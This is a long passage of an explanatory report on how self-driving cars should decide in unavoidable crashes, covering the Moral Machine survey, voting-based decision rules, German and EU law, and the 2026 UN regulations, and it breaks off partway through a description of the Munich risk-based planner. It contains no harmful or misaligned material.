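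Some comparisons needed more care. Passengers cannot cross a road illegally, so the researchers compared passengers with pedestrians only in scenarios without crossing signals.

The size of an effect also depends on which groups the software paired. Men always faced women, and the young always faced the old. Awad and colleagues estimate that adding scenarios with similar groups on both sides, and giving them equal weight, would roughly halve the effects of age, gender, fitness, status and species but leave the effect of the number of characters unchanged. If a car's software used these effects directly as weights, its decisions would therefore partly reflect a choice that the website's designers made for convenience.

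### The strongest preferences and the three groups of countries

The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. Respondents also favoured pedestrians who crossed legally, and they favoured executives over homeless people. Their preferences for women over men and athletes over overweight people were weaker but clear. The four characters they spared most often were a baby, a girl, a boy and a pregnant woman.

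Almost half a million users also answered questions about their age, gender, education, income, politics and religion. None of these characteristics reversed any of the nine preferences. Men and women both preferred to spare women, for example, but the preference was stronger among women.

The researchers then compared the 130 countries that had at least 100 respondents. They described each country by its nine effects and used a clustering method that groups countries with similar numbers. It produced three clusters:

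- Western: North America and many European countries.
- Eastern: many countries in the Far East, such as Japan and Taiwan, and Islamic countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
- Southern: Latin America, and France with some territories under French influence.

The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Southern respondents also had a weaker preference for humans over pets and stronger preferences for women and fit people. All three clusters favoured pedestrians who were crossing legally to a similar extent, although people in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of illegal crossing.

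Chen, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving*, infer from the cultural differences that a single ethical framework for all self-driving cars is unlikely. Awad and colleagues are more hopeful, because broad regions agree to a fair degree. The clusters differ mostly in how strong each preference is, which matters when two preferences conflict. People everywhere may prefer to spare a child over a pensioner, and two pensioners over one, but still disagree about whether to spare one child or two pensioners.

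### A sample that chose itself

Participants found the website themselves, often because it had spread online, and were not selected to represent their countries. Awad and colleagues accept that policymakers should not treat the results as conclusive evidence of what a society prefers. But they argue that the clusters match cultural groupings from earlier research, and that countries' answers vary with economic measures in plausible ways. Surveying representative samples in hundreds of countries, with nine attributes to test, would have been nearly impossible. They add that their sample probably resembles the internet users who will buy self-driving cars first.

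This last argument is weaker than it looks, because a rule about whom to hit also affects people who will never own such a car. The answers of young, technically minded visitors who might buy one are a poor guide to what elderly pedestrians think. The match with earlier research makes it unlikely that the differences between countries are just noise, but it cannot show that the average answer in any one country is right.

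### When people can choose equal treatment

The Moral Machine gave users no way to say that a car should ignore age or gender. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) tested how much this mattered with 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned half to a version that required a choice, such as killing men to save women or the reverse. The other half could also choose to treat both groups equally.

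When participants had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% saved women. When a third option let them choose equal treatment, 97.9% wanted the car to treat men and women equally. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

In their *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad and colleagues object to the wording. The first two options mentioned killing, but the third mentioned only treating lives equally. It could just as accurately have been worded as "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had already tested a more neutral version on another 843 people, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality remained high for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but it fell by 16 to 27 percentage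 points on half of the questions. A majority (53.1%) now wanted the car to favour people who obeyed the law.

Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from the Moral Machine. After making 13 decisions, users could set a slider for each attribute, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Among 585,531 users, the midpoint was the most common setting for gender, fitness, social status, pedestrians against passengers, and swerving against staying on course, but not for species, number, age or lawfulness. The sliders clearly contradicted users' earlier decisions only on social status. Users had tended to save executives over homeless people, but did not endorse that preference when they could state it directly.

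Under both methods, therefore, most people did not want cars to consider gender, fitness or status, but the results differed on age. About 80% of Bigman and Gray's first group wanted equal treatment of children and elderly people, whereas the slider users still favoured the young. The website set the sliders' starting positions using estimates from each user's forced choices, which may have biased the answers towards those choices. Bigman and Gray's wording may have biased answers in the opposite direction. Neither result is strong enough for a regulator to conclude that the public wants cars to favour children.

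Support for saving more lives is much more robust. In a separate experiment, Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, put people in a virtual car and found that they generally spared as many virtual people as possible. Bigman and Gray also asked 993 Americans to choose between two self-driving cars. The first car's decisions depended only on features of the situation, such as the number of people, while the second's also depended on people's age, gender and status. The first car received 89.9% of the votes.

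In a later critique, Paulo and Bigman point out that equal treatment can mean different things, and they propose the concept of impartiality instead. If a car must hit either one person or five, someone who ticks "treat equally" could want a coin toss, which would give everyone the same chance of survival, or could want the car to save the five, which would treat people equally in the sense that each life counts once.

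### Certain deaths and uncertain risks

Moral Machine scenarios specify exactly who is in front of the car and who will die, while real cars have only probabilities to go on. The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids made this objection in 2016. Berkey replies that it can help to think first about cases where the outcomes are certain, and that anyone can add probabilities afterwards.

In his example, a small car carrying two people has swerved to avoid an animal and stopped across both lanes of a country road. A self-driving SUV with one occupant cannot stop in time, and a truck driven by a human is approaching in the other lane. The table shows the SUV's three options and the expected deaths for each, calculated from Berkey's probabilities.

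| Option | Risk to the SUV's occupant | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Hit the stopped car | Probably a minor injury, 10% chance of a moderately serious one | About 1 |
| Swerve into a concrete wall | 30% chance of a serious injury, 2% chance of death | 0.02 |
| Cross in front of the truck | 10% chance of a minor injury | About 1.26 |

The last option is dangerous because the truck driver will probably swerve too. The truck has a 70% chance of hitting the stopped car, and if it does, there is a 90% chance that both people in the car die, so the expected number of deaths is 1.26 (0.7 × 0.9 × 2). A protective SUV would cross in front of the truck because that is the safest option for its occupant, even though it is the deadliest overall.

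The example resolves the objection to dilemmas in general, but not the objection to using the survey results. Only 23% of Bonnefon and colleagues' participants would sacrifice a passenger to save one pedestrian. That doesn't show that the other 77% would oppose the concrete wall, where the occupant has a 98% chance of survival. Neither survey measured how much risk people think a passenger should accept to protect someone else, and real cars would have to make that decision far more often than whether to kill a passenger. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of certainty is technologically unrealistic, and say they needed it to keep the project manageable.

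Another assumption in the survey was that the car recognizes people perfectly. Uber's software never classified Elaine Herzberg, who had a bicycle with her, as a pedestrian, and at times it classified her as a vehicle. Software that makes such errors can't reliably compare people's ages.

### Whether dilemma situations ever happen

Some engineers consider the debate a distraction. In Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026), David Twohig, a former director at the driverless taxi company Waymo, says that journalists and philosophers discuss these dilemmas but engineers do not, because they design the car never to get into one. He says that the car, unlike a human, should never react too late. According to the same article, Volvo Autonomous Solutions also disputes that such situations are realistic.

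Bonnefon and colleagues had already replied that even very unlikely events will happen once there are millions of self-driving cars. If a dilemma arose only once in a billion miles, a million cars each driving 10,000 miles a year would together face ten a year. Careful driving cannot prevent all of these, because some begin with another person's mistake, as in Berkey's example, where the SUV was being driven properly before a car ended up across its lane.

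No one knows how often a car has to choose whom to spare. Awad and colleagues point out that this is hard to estimate even for human drivers, because drivers who die cannot describe the choice they faced and survivors may not have noticed one. Crash data help only indirectly. Chen and colleagues used American crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and Californian reports of cars handing control back to a human, and they attribute a relatively large share of the reported accidents to errors in perceiving and classifying objects. Their paper is not very reliable, as it gives the wrong month for the Tempe crash and reverses Bonnefon and colleagues' finding about which cars people want to ride in. Even an accurate count of perception errors would not show how often a car had to choose between people.

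The Tempe crash supports part of each side's case. Uber's car reacted too late but did not have to choose whom to kill. This fits the engineers' view that better prediction and braking would save more lives than a rule for dilemmas.

The engineers' argument is therefore a good reason to spend little time on dilemmas, but cars still need a rule for them. Always braking in lane is one such rule, and it means the car hits whoever is in front when it cannot stop in time. This may well be the best rule, since it is simple and predictable and requires no judgement about anyone's age, but engineers who adopt it are still deciding who bears the risk.

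### From what people prefer to what is right

Even a perfect survey would show only what people prefer. Bigman and Gray ask what would have happened if the Moral Machine had made people choose between black and white victims. The answers might have revealed racial bias, but nobody would take this as a reason to build cars that discriminate by race. Some of the actual results are open to the same doubt. In countries with greater economic inequality, respondents favoured high-status characters more strongly, so the survey may have measured an existing injustice rather than a considered moral view.

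Awad and colleagues agree that public opinion should not necessarily have the final say. But they argue that policymakers still need to know what the public thinks, because people who find the rules repugnant will not buy the cars or tolerate them on the roads. For example, Germany's ethics rules prohibit distinctions based on personal features such as age, and Awad and colleagues expect a strong backlash when a car following such rules kills a child to spare an adult.

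This argument, like the one for Auto GCAS, is that a safety system protects nobody if people refuse to use it. Public preferences therefore limit which rules can work in practice. A government that believed age should not count could accept this and still keep age out of the software, as long as it explained its reasons before the first such crash.

### Turning the answers into a decision rule

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, went further and built a decision rule from the Moral Machine data. They would use it only when a car has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law does not settle what to do. The method has four steps:

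1. Collect people's choices between pairs of outcomes. The researchers had 18,254,285 choices from 1,303,778 people.
2. Estimate each person's weights for 23 features of an outcome, such as the number of girls or elderly men it would kill and whether they are crossing legally. An outcome's score is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight.
3. Average the weights over everyone.
4. In a dilemma, calculate the score of each available outcome with the average weights and choose the highest.

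The second step assumes that people choose somewhat inconsistently. If β is a person's list of weights, and X and Z are the features of two outcomes, the person picks X with probability Φ(β · (X − Z)). Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the probability is 50% when the two scores are equal and approaches 100% as X's score rises further above Z's. The software searches for the weights that make the person's actual choices most probable.

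The result is a weighted cost function whose weights come from the public. The researchers call it voting because of a theorem. Under their model, the outcome with the highest average score would win or tie under any voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all outcomes alike, and never makes an outcome lose because it gained support. The car can therefore compare a few numbers in a fraction of a second instead of running an election.

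In 3,000 test cases, the averaged weights picked the same winner as a simulated vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. Averaging therefore loses little information, but the individual models may still be inaccurate, because each rests on about 14 answers, fewer than the 23 weights the software had to estimate. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and report that later work reduced it by assuming that people's weights follow a common pattern. They also describe a version for a food charity in Pittsburgh, in which donors, volunteers and recipient organisations helped to decide where donations go. Many of these voters answered as many as 100 questions, and the models predicted roughly 90% of their choices correctly. The voters also knew the subject and had a stake in the result, whereas Moral Machine users may have clicked through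 in a few minutes.

Averaging can also leave a minority with no influence on the cases it cares about. Suppose 60% of people give youth a weight of 3 and legal crossing a weight of 1, and the other 40% do the opposite. The averages are 2.2 for youth and 1.8 for legal crossing, so a car choosing between a young person crossing illegally and an older person crossing legally always spares the young person. The 40% lose all of these cases, whereas under a proportional rule they would lose 60%. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) takes its title from this kind of worry.

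A small minority can also decide cases based on a trait to which nearly everyone else gives no weight. Suppose 98% of people give gender a weight of zero, and 2% give women a weight of 1. The average is 0.02, so if the car must hit either a man or a woman and nothing else distinguishes them, it will hit the man every time. Averaging also treats a person who is indifferent to gender the same as one who thinks a car must never consider it, because both have a weight of zero.

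The designers could prevent this by removing gender, fitness and age from the list of features. But then they, or a legislature, would have made the most disputed decision, which features should count, before anyone voted.

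## Germany's ethics rules and its 2021 law on self-driving cars

In 2021 Germany's parliament passed the world's first law with a rule on dilemma situations for self-driving cars. The rule forbids the software to weigh human lives by personal characteristics such as age or gender, even though many people surveyed would spare the young. Parliament was following a government ethics commission, which had relied on a court judgment about hijacked airliners.

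### The 2006 judgment on hijacked airliners

In January 2003, an armed man hijacked a light aircraft, circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. The authorities evacuated the city centre, and he landed once they had met his demands. Parliament passed the Aviation Security Act in 2005 with this incident and the attacks of 11 September 2001 in mind. Section 14(3) allowed the air force to shoot down an aircraft if someone meant to use it to kill people and nothing else could stop it. Only the defence minister or the minister's deputy could give the order, and the air force first had to try to warn and divert the aircraft.

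Six people who often flew challenged the provision because they might one day be on such an aircraft. The Federal Constitutional Court declared it void in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*. One reason was that the constitution lets the armed forces help in a disaster but not with military weapons. The other reason, which matters for cars, was human dignity.

Article 2 of the German constitution, the Basic Law, protects life, but parliament may limit that right by statute. Article 1 makes human dignity inviolable. The judges read the two articles together, so a statute may sometimes allow the state to take a life, but never in a way that treats the person as a mere object. Passengers on a hijacked aircraft can neither escape nor influence what happens. The judges argued that if the state kills them to save others, it uses them as a means and denies them the value that every human being has.

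Suppose hijackers hold an aircraft with 100 passengers, and there is an 80% chance that they will fly it into a tower with 1,000 people inside. Not counting the hijackers, the expected number of deaths is 880 (0.8 × 1,100) if the state holds back and 100 if it shoots the aircraft down. Under the judgment, the state still may not shoot it down. The ban on killing innocent passengers is a hard constraint, so the answer would be the same with 10,000 people in the tower.

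The judges also rejected several arguments for making an exception:

- Passengers accept the risk when they board. The judges called this "an entirely preposterous fiction".
- The passengers are doomed anyway. Dignity does not depend on how long a person has left to live, and the authorities can rarely be sure that nobody on board could survive.
- The passengers have become part of the weapon. This treats people as things, which is exactly what Article 1 forbids.
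- People must sacrifice themselves if the community's survival depends on it. The judges left open whether such a duty exists, because a hijacking of this kind does not threaten to destroy the state.
- The state must protect the people on the ground. It must, but only by means that the constitution allows.

A pilots' association told the court that fighter crews can see little of what happens inside another aircraft, so a minister would have to act on suspicion. The judges found this convincing and gave it weight. But their main argument does not depend on it, because the passengers would be innocent even if the minister knew exactly what was happening on board.

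The court saw no violation of dignity in shooting down an aircraft that carries only attackers, because they are responsible for the danger and can end it by turning away. In that case the court did weigh competing interests, and it found that protecting the people on the ground could justify killing the attackers.

The court therefore treated killing innocent people very differently from failing to save them. That distinction is harder to apply to a driverless car, because the same software makes the car brake, turn or stay on course. If the car keeps going and hits five people, it is not obvious whether its makers have killed them or merely failed to save them.

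The judges ruled only that parliament may not declare in advance that killing people by shooting down an airliner is lawful. They did not decide whether a minister or pilot who shot one down anyway would be guilty of a crime.

### The ethics commission's rules

In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed fourteen people to write ethical guidelines for self-driving cars. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, led the group. Its members included philosophers, lawyers, a Catholic bishop, the head of Germany's largest motoring club, and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) published twenty rules, five of which bear directly on deaths and injuries:

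- Rule 2: protecting people comes before all other considerations of usefulness. The state should license automated driving only if it promises less harm than human driving.
- Rule 5: designers must try to prevent dilemma situations from arising at all, for example through defensive driving, better brakes or limits on where a car may operate.
- Rule 7: if harm is unavoidable, the car must accept damage to animals or property in order to prevent injury to people.
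- Rule 8: programmers cannot write a standard rule for genuine dilemmas, such as a choice between one human life and another, that is beyond ethical question.
- Rule 9: software may not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It is also forbidden to offset victims against one another, though general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". People who take part in creating a traffic risk must not sacrifice people who do not.

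Rule 7 is a strict priority order with people at the top. The commission saw that following it could still lead to injuries, because damage to property can go on to harm people. A car that swerves into a road tanker may cause an oil spill, and one that hits an electrical installation could black out a city. A perfect rule would require cars to predict these consequences, which they cannot do yet, so the commission preferred a simple rule that works in most accidents.

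Rule 8 draws on a distinction in German criminal law between whether an act is unlawful and whether the person who did it deserves blame. In 1951 the lawyer Hans Welzel invented a case in which a runaway goods wagon is about to hit a passenger train. A railway official diverts it onto a siding, where it kills three workers. Welzel did not consider him culpable. In the commission's view, a driver who kills one person to save several likewise acts unlawfully but does not necessarily deserve blame. A court can judge the driver afterwards, when it knows how little time the driver had, but a programmer decides in advance and cannot use time pressure as an excuse.

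This is a good reason not to base rules for cars on criminal court verdicts. But the programmer still has to choose a rule, since always braking in lane is itself a rule. The commission partly recognised this and asked for a public agency to collect the lessons of real accidents.

The commission did not want safety to override every other value either. It opposed making automated driving compulsory merely because it is safer. It also wanted people to keep the right to drive when tired, and compared a car that won't start for a tired driver with a care robot that forces a patient to take medicine. The comparison is weak because a patient who refuses medicine mainly risks their own health, while a driver who falls asleep may kill someone else.

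### What the commission could not settle

Rule 9 forbids offsetting victims but allows programming that reduces their number. To reconcile the two, the commission argued that a programmer, unlike a minister who orders a plane shot down, doesn't know who will be hurt. Software that minimises the number of victims could therefore be compatible with human dignity, if it lowered the risk "to every single road user in equal measure". Such software would have been in the interest even of the people it later harmed. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, where nobody can know beforehand which few people the vaccine will injure.

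The commission then refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It called every killing or serious injury by an automated car a wrong. Such cars could still be sold, because the commission treated them like airbags. If an airbag misfires and kills someone, the death is a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it took every precaution people could reasonably expect.

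The members could not agree on whether a car should hit one person to save others when all of them are already in danger. Suppose a car is skidding towards three pedestrians and will kill them all unless it steers to hit only one. Steering puts nobody new in danger and saves two people. The commission thought it might be reasonable to require the option that kills the fewest people, but it called for further study. The 2006 judgment may explain some of the difficulty. The pedestrian whom the car still hits would have died anyway, but the judges had refused to accept that as a reason for killing airline passengers.

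The commission also considered the people inside the car. In its example, a highly automated car on a hillside road detects several children playing ahead. A human driver could choose to drive off the cliff to avoid them. If a programmer makes that choice for the driver, even for good reasons, someone else has decided that the driver will die. The commission held that nobody has a duty to give up their life like this, so protecting oneself does not automatically rank below protecting others. But it also held that people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who do not.

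Both principles can apply to the same crash. The children did not create the risk the car poses, so the passenger may not sacrifice them, but the passenger has no duty to die for them either. The report doesn't define who counts as uninvolved. A pedestrian on the pavement clearly does, but a cyclist or someone in another car is harder to classify. So is a child asleep in a robot taxi, who is a passenger but did not choose to put a car on the road.

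### Does it matter that nobody knows the victims in advance?

Christoph Lütge, a professor of business ethics and a member of the commission, defended its distinction between hijacked aircraft and self-driving cars in the Technical University of Munich interview *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*. He argued that a hijacked aircraft contains real people whom the authorities can identify, and that nobody may decide to cause their deaths. A car manufacturer, by contrast, writes a general program to reduce casualties without knowing or classifying the victims. Lütge added that the number of people hurt is not the only consideration, and that a car that could either graze several people or fatally injure one should graze the several.

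In another version of the cliff example, with a single child, he said that programmers may not sacrifice the driver and the car can only brake as hard as possible. Nobody in the car would die, and the child would bear all the danger. His answer fits the commission's view that drivers have no duty to die for others, but it also shows that the permission to reduce casualties has limits he did not specify. For example, he did not explain whether the car should still stay on the road if there were five children.

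The distinction between known and unknown victims is less clear than Lütge suggests. When parliament passed the Aviation Security Act, it did not know who would be on a hijacked aircraft either, and the people who challenged the law were just frequent flyers. In both cases, someone writes a general rule that is later applied to particular people. A minister assesses the situation before ordering an aircraft shot down, while a car's software applies the rule without any further human decision. It is hard to see why leaving out that decision would show more respect for the person who dies.

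The argument that everyone benefits in advance might also have justified the aviation law. Most people fly and spend time in buildings, so if hijacked passengers would almost certainly die anyway, a policy of shooting down their aircraft could lower nearly everyone's total risk. The judges still refused to infer consent from boarding an aircraft, and they would probably not accept a lower average risk as enough to justify a rule for cars.

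Even when the program saves lives overall, it may not reduce everyone's risk. In a hypothetical city, 100,000 people always walk alone and another 100,000 always walk in groups of five. Twelve times a year, a car must kill either one lone walker or a whole group. The group is ahead of the car in six of these cases, and the lone walker is in the other six.

| Rule for the car | Lone walkers killed each year | Group walkers killed each year | Total |
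|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 6 | 30 | 36 |
| Kill the fewest people | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The second rule saves 24 lives a year but fails the commission's condition that the risk must fall equally for everyone, because it doubles the risk for people who walk alone. It would meet the condition if all 200,000 residents spent half their time alone and half in groups, because each person's yearly risk would then fall from 18 to 6 in 100,000. The vaccination comparison works in this second city but not in the first, where anyone can predict that the people who walk alone will face a higher risk.

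The result also depends on what the cars are compared with. If human drivers had got into ten times as many of these situations and always stayed in lane, they would have killed 60 lone walkers a year. Cars that kill the fewest people would then make lone walkers much safer than they were with human drivers, but less safe than they would be with cars that always stay in lane. The commission did not specify which comparison counts.

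A more persuasive difference between aircraft and cars is how likely the victims are to die. Shooting down an airliner almost always kills everyone on board. A car that brakes and steers usually leaves each person some chance of survival, and often a good one. The European Court of Human Rights relied on such a difference in *Finogenov v. Russia*, a case about the gas that Russian forces pumped into a Moscow theatre in 2002 to end a hostage-taking. The court found that the decision to use the dangerous gas did not itself violate the hostages' right to life, largely because they had a real chance of surviving. The gas was also meant to rescue the people it endangered, whereas a pedestrian gains nothing when a car steers towards him.

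This difference is one of degree. It helps justify software that moves a small risk from five people to one, but does much less to justify steering at a lone pedestrian at 60 mph, which is nearly as certain to kill as a missile. The commission's permission to reduce injuries is therefore easier to defend in the ordinary cases that people rarely discuss than in the dilemmas it is known for.

Some critics think that even this permission goes too far. The philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin, who spoke to the commission about dilemma situations, holds that trading lives off against one another to get the best total conflicts with a constitutional order. A cost function that adds up deaths ignores the rights that a constitution gives each person, which the state may not trade away for a better total. The Austrian lawyer Iris Eisenberger also considers it impermissible to program a car to kill the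 smallest number of people. *Tod durch Algorithmus?* (von Ungern-Sternberg, 2019) describes the related worry that if the law permits algorithms to decide about life and death, people may take this as approval of the idea that some lives are worth more than others.

This worry has more force against sorting people by age than against counting them. A program that saves five people instead of one can still give all six equal weight. Nida-Rümelin's objection does apply to counting, but taken strictly it is hard to reconcile with ordinary traffic policy. Governments set speed limits knowing that a higher limit will kill more people, and they accept some of those deaths to allow faster travel. A defender of his view could reply that setting a speed limit doesn't involve steering a vehicle at anyone.

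Other critics think the ban on offsetting is too strict. Eric Hilgendorf, a criminal lawyer who led the commission's working group on unavoidable harm, suspects that lawyers can treat one life as equal to any number of lives only while such choices stay hypothetical. The commission noted that the 2006 judgment is controversial among constitutional lawyers and philosophers, but advised lawmakers to follow it.

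### The accident-avoidance clause of 2021

Parliament adopted only some of the commission's rules. Its Autonomous Driving Act, in force since July 2021, amended the Road Traffic Act to allow cars without a driver in approved operating areas. Section 1e(2) of the amended act requires each such car to have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

1. It is designed to avoid and reduce harm.
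2. If it cannot avoid harming one of several legal interests, meaning goods that the law protects, it takes their importance into account and gives human life the highest priority.
3. If it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it does not weigh them further by personal characteristics.

The second condition roughly matches Rule 7, but it gives top priority to "human life", whereas the commission had written of preventing personal injury. An injury is presumably more important than property damage, and a car must take that into account, but the clause does not establish how much more important it is, or whether any amount of property damage could outweigh a slight injury.

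The third condition rules out some software that would save lives. Suppose a car must hit either a man of 80 or a man of 25, and the impact would kill the older man with a probability of 40% and the younger one with a probability of 10%. Software that minimised expected deaths would use their ages and steer towards the younger man. If the condition forbids this, as its wording suggests, the car needs another rule, such as staying in its lane. If each man is ahead of the car half the time, staying in lane results in 0.25 expected deaths per crash instead of 0.1, so equal treatment adds 0.15.

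A manufacturer might reply that it values both lives equally and is only estimating the danger. But age alone would then shift protection from the younger man to the older one. The clause doesn't make clear whether it forbids using personal characteristics only when valuing a life or also when estimating risk.

In the 2021 law, Parliament left out the ban on offsetting victims and the rule against sacrificing uninvolved people, and it did not require cars to save the greater number. A government decree of June 2022 filled one gap by providing that a car must not rank the protection of other people below that of its occupants. A representative of Mercedes had earlier announced that its self-driving cars would put their occupants first. The decree forbids a car that always saves its passengers, but it permits one that treats both groups equally or puts pedestrians first.

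### A crash the law decides and one it does not

A driverless taxi comes round a bend and cannot stop in time to avoid a dog. It can hit the dog, swerve into an empty parked van, or swerve the other way towards a cyclist, with a 5% chance of killing her. The first two options put nobody at risk. Under the law, the taxi must not swerve towards the cyclist, however valuable the dog or the van. The law is unclear about whether it should hit the dog or the van. The commission would have it hit the van, because the commission ranked the protection of highly developed animals above simple damage to property.

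In practice, swerving usually carries some risk. If hitting the van had a one in a million chance of killing the taxi's passenger, a strict priority for human life would require the taxi to hit the dog. The act does not specify a probability below which a risk to life can be ignored, so the manufacturer has to choose one.

Suppose a lorry drops its load in front of a driverless car with one passenger. The car has three options, and everyone involved is about the same age. The probabilities in the table are invented.

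| Option | Who is in danger | Chance of death for each person | Chance of serious but non-fatal injury for each | Expected deaths | Expected serious injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | Three cyclists | 4% | 40% | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| Swerve onto the pavement | One pedestrian | 8% | 70% | 0.08 | 0.7 |
| Steer into a wall | The passenger | 10% | 30% | 0.10 | 0.3 |

The pavement has the fewest expected deaths, and the wall has the fewest expected serious injuries. Braking in lane gives the lowest risk of death to any one person. Each option is therefore best under some reasonable reading of "avoid and reduce harm".

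The act does not establish that software should add up small risks to different people, so giving human life the highest priority does not necessarily favour the pavement, even though expected deaths are lowest there, at 0.08. If the risks should not be added up, the pedestrian, at 8%, may have a stronger claim to protection than the three cyclists at 4% each. The commission's rule about uninvolved people would have excluded the pavement, but parliament did not adopt it. The decree prevents the car from rejecting the wall merely because its own passenger would be hurt, but not from choosing the pavement because expected deaths are lowest there.

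The choice between the pavement and the wall also requires comparing deaths with injuries. Suppose a death counts as k times as bad as a serious injury. The expected harm is then 0.08k + 0.7 on the pavement and 0.10k + 0.3 at the wall, so the wall is better only if k is below 20. Any car whose software adds up harms needs a value for k, and German law does not provide one. If one manufacturer set k at 10 and another set it at 50, the first company's car would steer for the wall and the second's for the pavement, both apparently within the law.

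Lütge foresaw this problem in 2017 and proposed that a neutral body maintain a catalogue of scenarios with agreed standards and test cars against it before sale. This would make manufacturers' choices more consistent, but the body would still need to justify its own value for k.

### The EU's rules of 2022

The European Commission (2022) adopted technical rules for approving fully automated vehicles on 5 August 2022. The rules are in force and contain a dilemma clause that closely follows Germany's. A car must detect the risk of a collision, brake or steer to avoid collisions that its designers could reasonably foresee, and minimise risks to its occupants and other road users. If the car cannot avoid putting one human life or another at risk, it may not weigh personal characteristics. It also may not rank people outside the vehicle below people inside.

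| Issue | 2017 commission | German act and decree | EU rules of 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life against property | People first | Human life first | No ranking in the dilemma clause |
| Age, gender and similar traits | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Occupants against others | No duty to sacrifice oneself, but no sacrifice of uninvolved people | Others may not rank below occupants | Others may not rank below occupants |
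| More people against fewer | No offsetting, though general reduction may be justifiable | No explicit rule | No explicit rule |
| Legal force | Advice only | Binding | Binding |

The EU rules add that a car's strategy for avoiding or softening a collision should take account of how vulnerable the road users are. This seems to favour pedestrians over people in cars, because pedestrians have no metal around them. But old age also makes a person more vulnerable in a crash, and age is a personal characteristic. The two clauses would therefore give conflicting guidance to a car with the two men of 80 and 25 in front of it. The easiest way to reconcile them is to consider only how someone is travelling, for example on foot, by bicycle or in a car.

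A duty to "minimise risks" could also require a car to steer towards one person to save five. A lawyer who reads the phrase alongside the 2006 judgment would probably reject that interpretation, but one who starts from the state's duty to protect life might accept it. Under that interpretation, the EU rules would require something the German commission refused to endorse.

### The UN regulations of 2026

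On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global regulations for fully driverless systems. It adopted two texts because countries belong to different agreements and approve cars in different ways. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves a vehicle before sale. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) identifies the other text as Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which is for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars.

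UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the rules require a driverless system to perform at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers must show that it poses no unreasonable risk, monitor it on the road and record safety data. A Japanese official explained that the rules rely less on fixed tests than on a manufacturer's own safety case and its monitoring after sale, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026).

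The closest thing to a dilemma clause in published accounts is a general duty to limit harm. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's analysis, quotes the draft global technical regulation, under which a car must not cause a collision and must aim to make an unavoidable one less severe. This duty resembles the first condition of the German act, but it does not indicate whether age may count, whether passengers may come first, or how to compare a death with an injury. UN News mentions no ban on weighing personal characteristics either, but a news summary can omit one clause of a long regulation, so the UN texts may still contain such a ban.

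During the drafting, a group called Sentient Futures asked for animals to count as "other road users". Experts noted that the draft already described how animals behave on roads, but some objected that the change might require cars to respond to insects. The experts postponed the decision to a meeting in July 2026. German law already puts human life above animals, so counting animals as road users would not by itself conflict with it, but could make manufacturers do more to avoid hitting a deer when no person is at risk.

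UN News expected the new rules to enter into force about a month after the vote, but early 2027 is more likely for Regulation No. 185, because countries normally have six months to object. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 binds manufacturers only once a country writes it into national law. Sandhu and colleagues expect Canada to update its standards "in the coming years".

Countries that apply a UN regulation of the first kind generally accept one another's approvals. If No. 185 turns out to have no dilemma clause, a car approved under it elsewhere could reach Europe without anyone having checked whether its software weighs people by age. Germany and the EU would then have to enforce their own ban separately.

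## Two planning methods for self-driving cars: weighing risk and keeping to duties

The German and EU rules forbid a few grounds for choosing between people, but they leave carmakers to decide how a car picks its path. A self-driving car makes that choice many times a second, usually when nobody's life is in immediate danger. If it moves half a metre to the left while passing a cyclist, the cyclist is safer but the car's passenger is closer to oncoming traffic. Each such move shifts a small risk from one person to another, and over millions of journeys this affects who gets hurt.

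Researchers at the Technical University of Munich built a planner that estimates everyone's risk and uses a formula to share it out. The driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed a method in which the car follows a list of duties, such as keeping a safe distance, and may make any maneuver that doesn't violate them.

### How the Munich planner estimates risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe software that repeats four steps:

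1. It generates many candidate paths from the car's current position and speed, and estimates the risk to each road user on each path.
2. It sorts the paths into four levels of validity. A path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk drops to a lower level.
3. It calculates a cost for every path in the highest level that still contains any.
4. It follows the path with the lowest cost for one time step, then starts again.

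Risk here means expected harm, p × H, where p is the probability of a collision and H is the harm it would do on a scale from 0 to 1.

To estimate p, a neural network predicts the most likely path of each nearby road user, with a normal distribution around it that is wider where the prediction is less certain. The planner then calculates how likely each road user is to be in the space the car will occupy at each moment.

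Two formulas give H. The first estimates how abruptly a crash would change the velocity of road user A in a collision with road user B:

Δv = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

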